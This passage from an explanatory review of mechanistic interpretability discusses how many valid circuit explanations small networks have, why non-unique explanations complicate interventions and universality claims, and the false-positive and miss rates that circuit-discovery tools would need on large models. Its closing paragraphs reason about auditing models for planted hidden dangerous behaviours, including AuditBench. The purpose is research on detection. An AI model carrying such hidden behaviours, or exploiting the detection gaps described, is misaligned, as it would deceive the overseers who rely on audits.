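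As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. The search that started from circuits never found exactly one explanation for a network. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

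Some of these explanations conflict less than their number suggests. Suppose a neuron adds its two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if the threshold for "on" is 0.5, and an AND gate if it is 1.5. If the later neurons are compatible with both labels, the method counts two explanations, although both follow from the fact that the neuron adds. Adding an idle neuron to a valid circuit also produces another valid circuit.

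Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it is useful for predicting and controlling the network. Physicists can describe the same system with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. On this view, several explanations are acceptable if they predict the same result for every intervention.

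But explanations that pass the usual tests sometimes predict different results for the same intervention. If two separate circuits can each do a task alone, someone who knows about only one will expect ablating it to ruin the behaviour, when the other circuit may preserve it. The reply therefore works only for interventions where the explanations predict the same result, and researchers have to check which those are. In Pythia models, repeated searches for a copying circuit found different connections that were largely interchangeable, which supports the reply in that case. Li and Subramani found that two attribution methods gave mostly different circuits for the same task, but this is harder to interpret because nobody has shown that those circuits are interchangeable.

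Non-uniqueness also makes claims of universality harder to support. If a network has thousands of valid explanations, a researcher who searches it for a circuit found in another network has a good chance of finding a match. Such a match is convincing only if the same search usually fails on networks known to solve the task differently.

### What would be good enough for a large model

To be useful on a large model, a tool needs a very low false-positive rate. With 32,768 autoencoder features per layer, the size Yin and colleagues used for GPT-2, two layers have about 1.07 billion possible connections between them. If the tool wrongly reported one in 100,000 of these, it would add more than 10,000 false connections.

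A tool also has to run on a feasible amount of compute. Attribution patching needs an additional forward and backward pass for every prompt. CircuitLasso avoids these passes, but the compute its regression needs grows with the square of the number of features. Yin and colleagues ran it on models with up to 9 billion parameters. The true circuits in those models are unknown, so its error rates there are too. The method also observes activity without intervening, so it could connect two features that share a cause but don't affect each other.

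Yin and colleagues consider false connections generally worse than missed ones. That makes sense if the goal is a readable account of how a model does a task. For alignment, though, much of the value of inspecting a model comes from being sure that nothing important was missed. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous hidden behaviour, and a tool with no false alarms detects such behaviours half the time. If the tool finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 5%. With a miss rate of 1%, it would fall to about 0.1%.

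A tool would have to find about 300 planted behaviours in a row before researchers could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1%. Among the benchmarks from 2026, *AuditBench* comes closest to measuring a miss rate on realistic language models, though it scores whole investigations rather than the recovery of circuits. Even if an investigator found the hidden behaviour in all 56 of its models, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%. That limit would apply only to behaviours similar to the planted ones, and the artificial data suggest that autoencoders are most likely to miss features that are rarely active.
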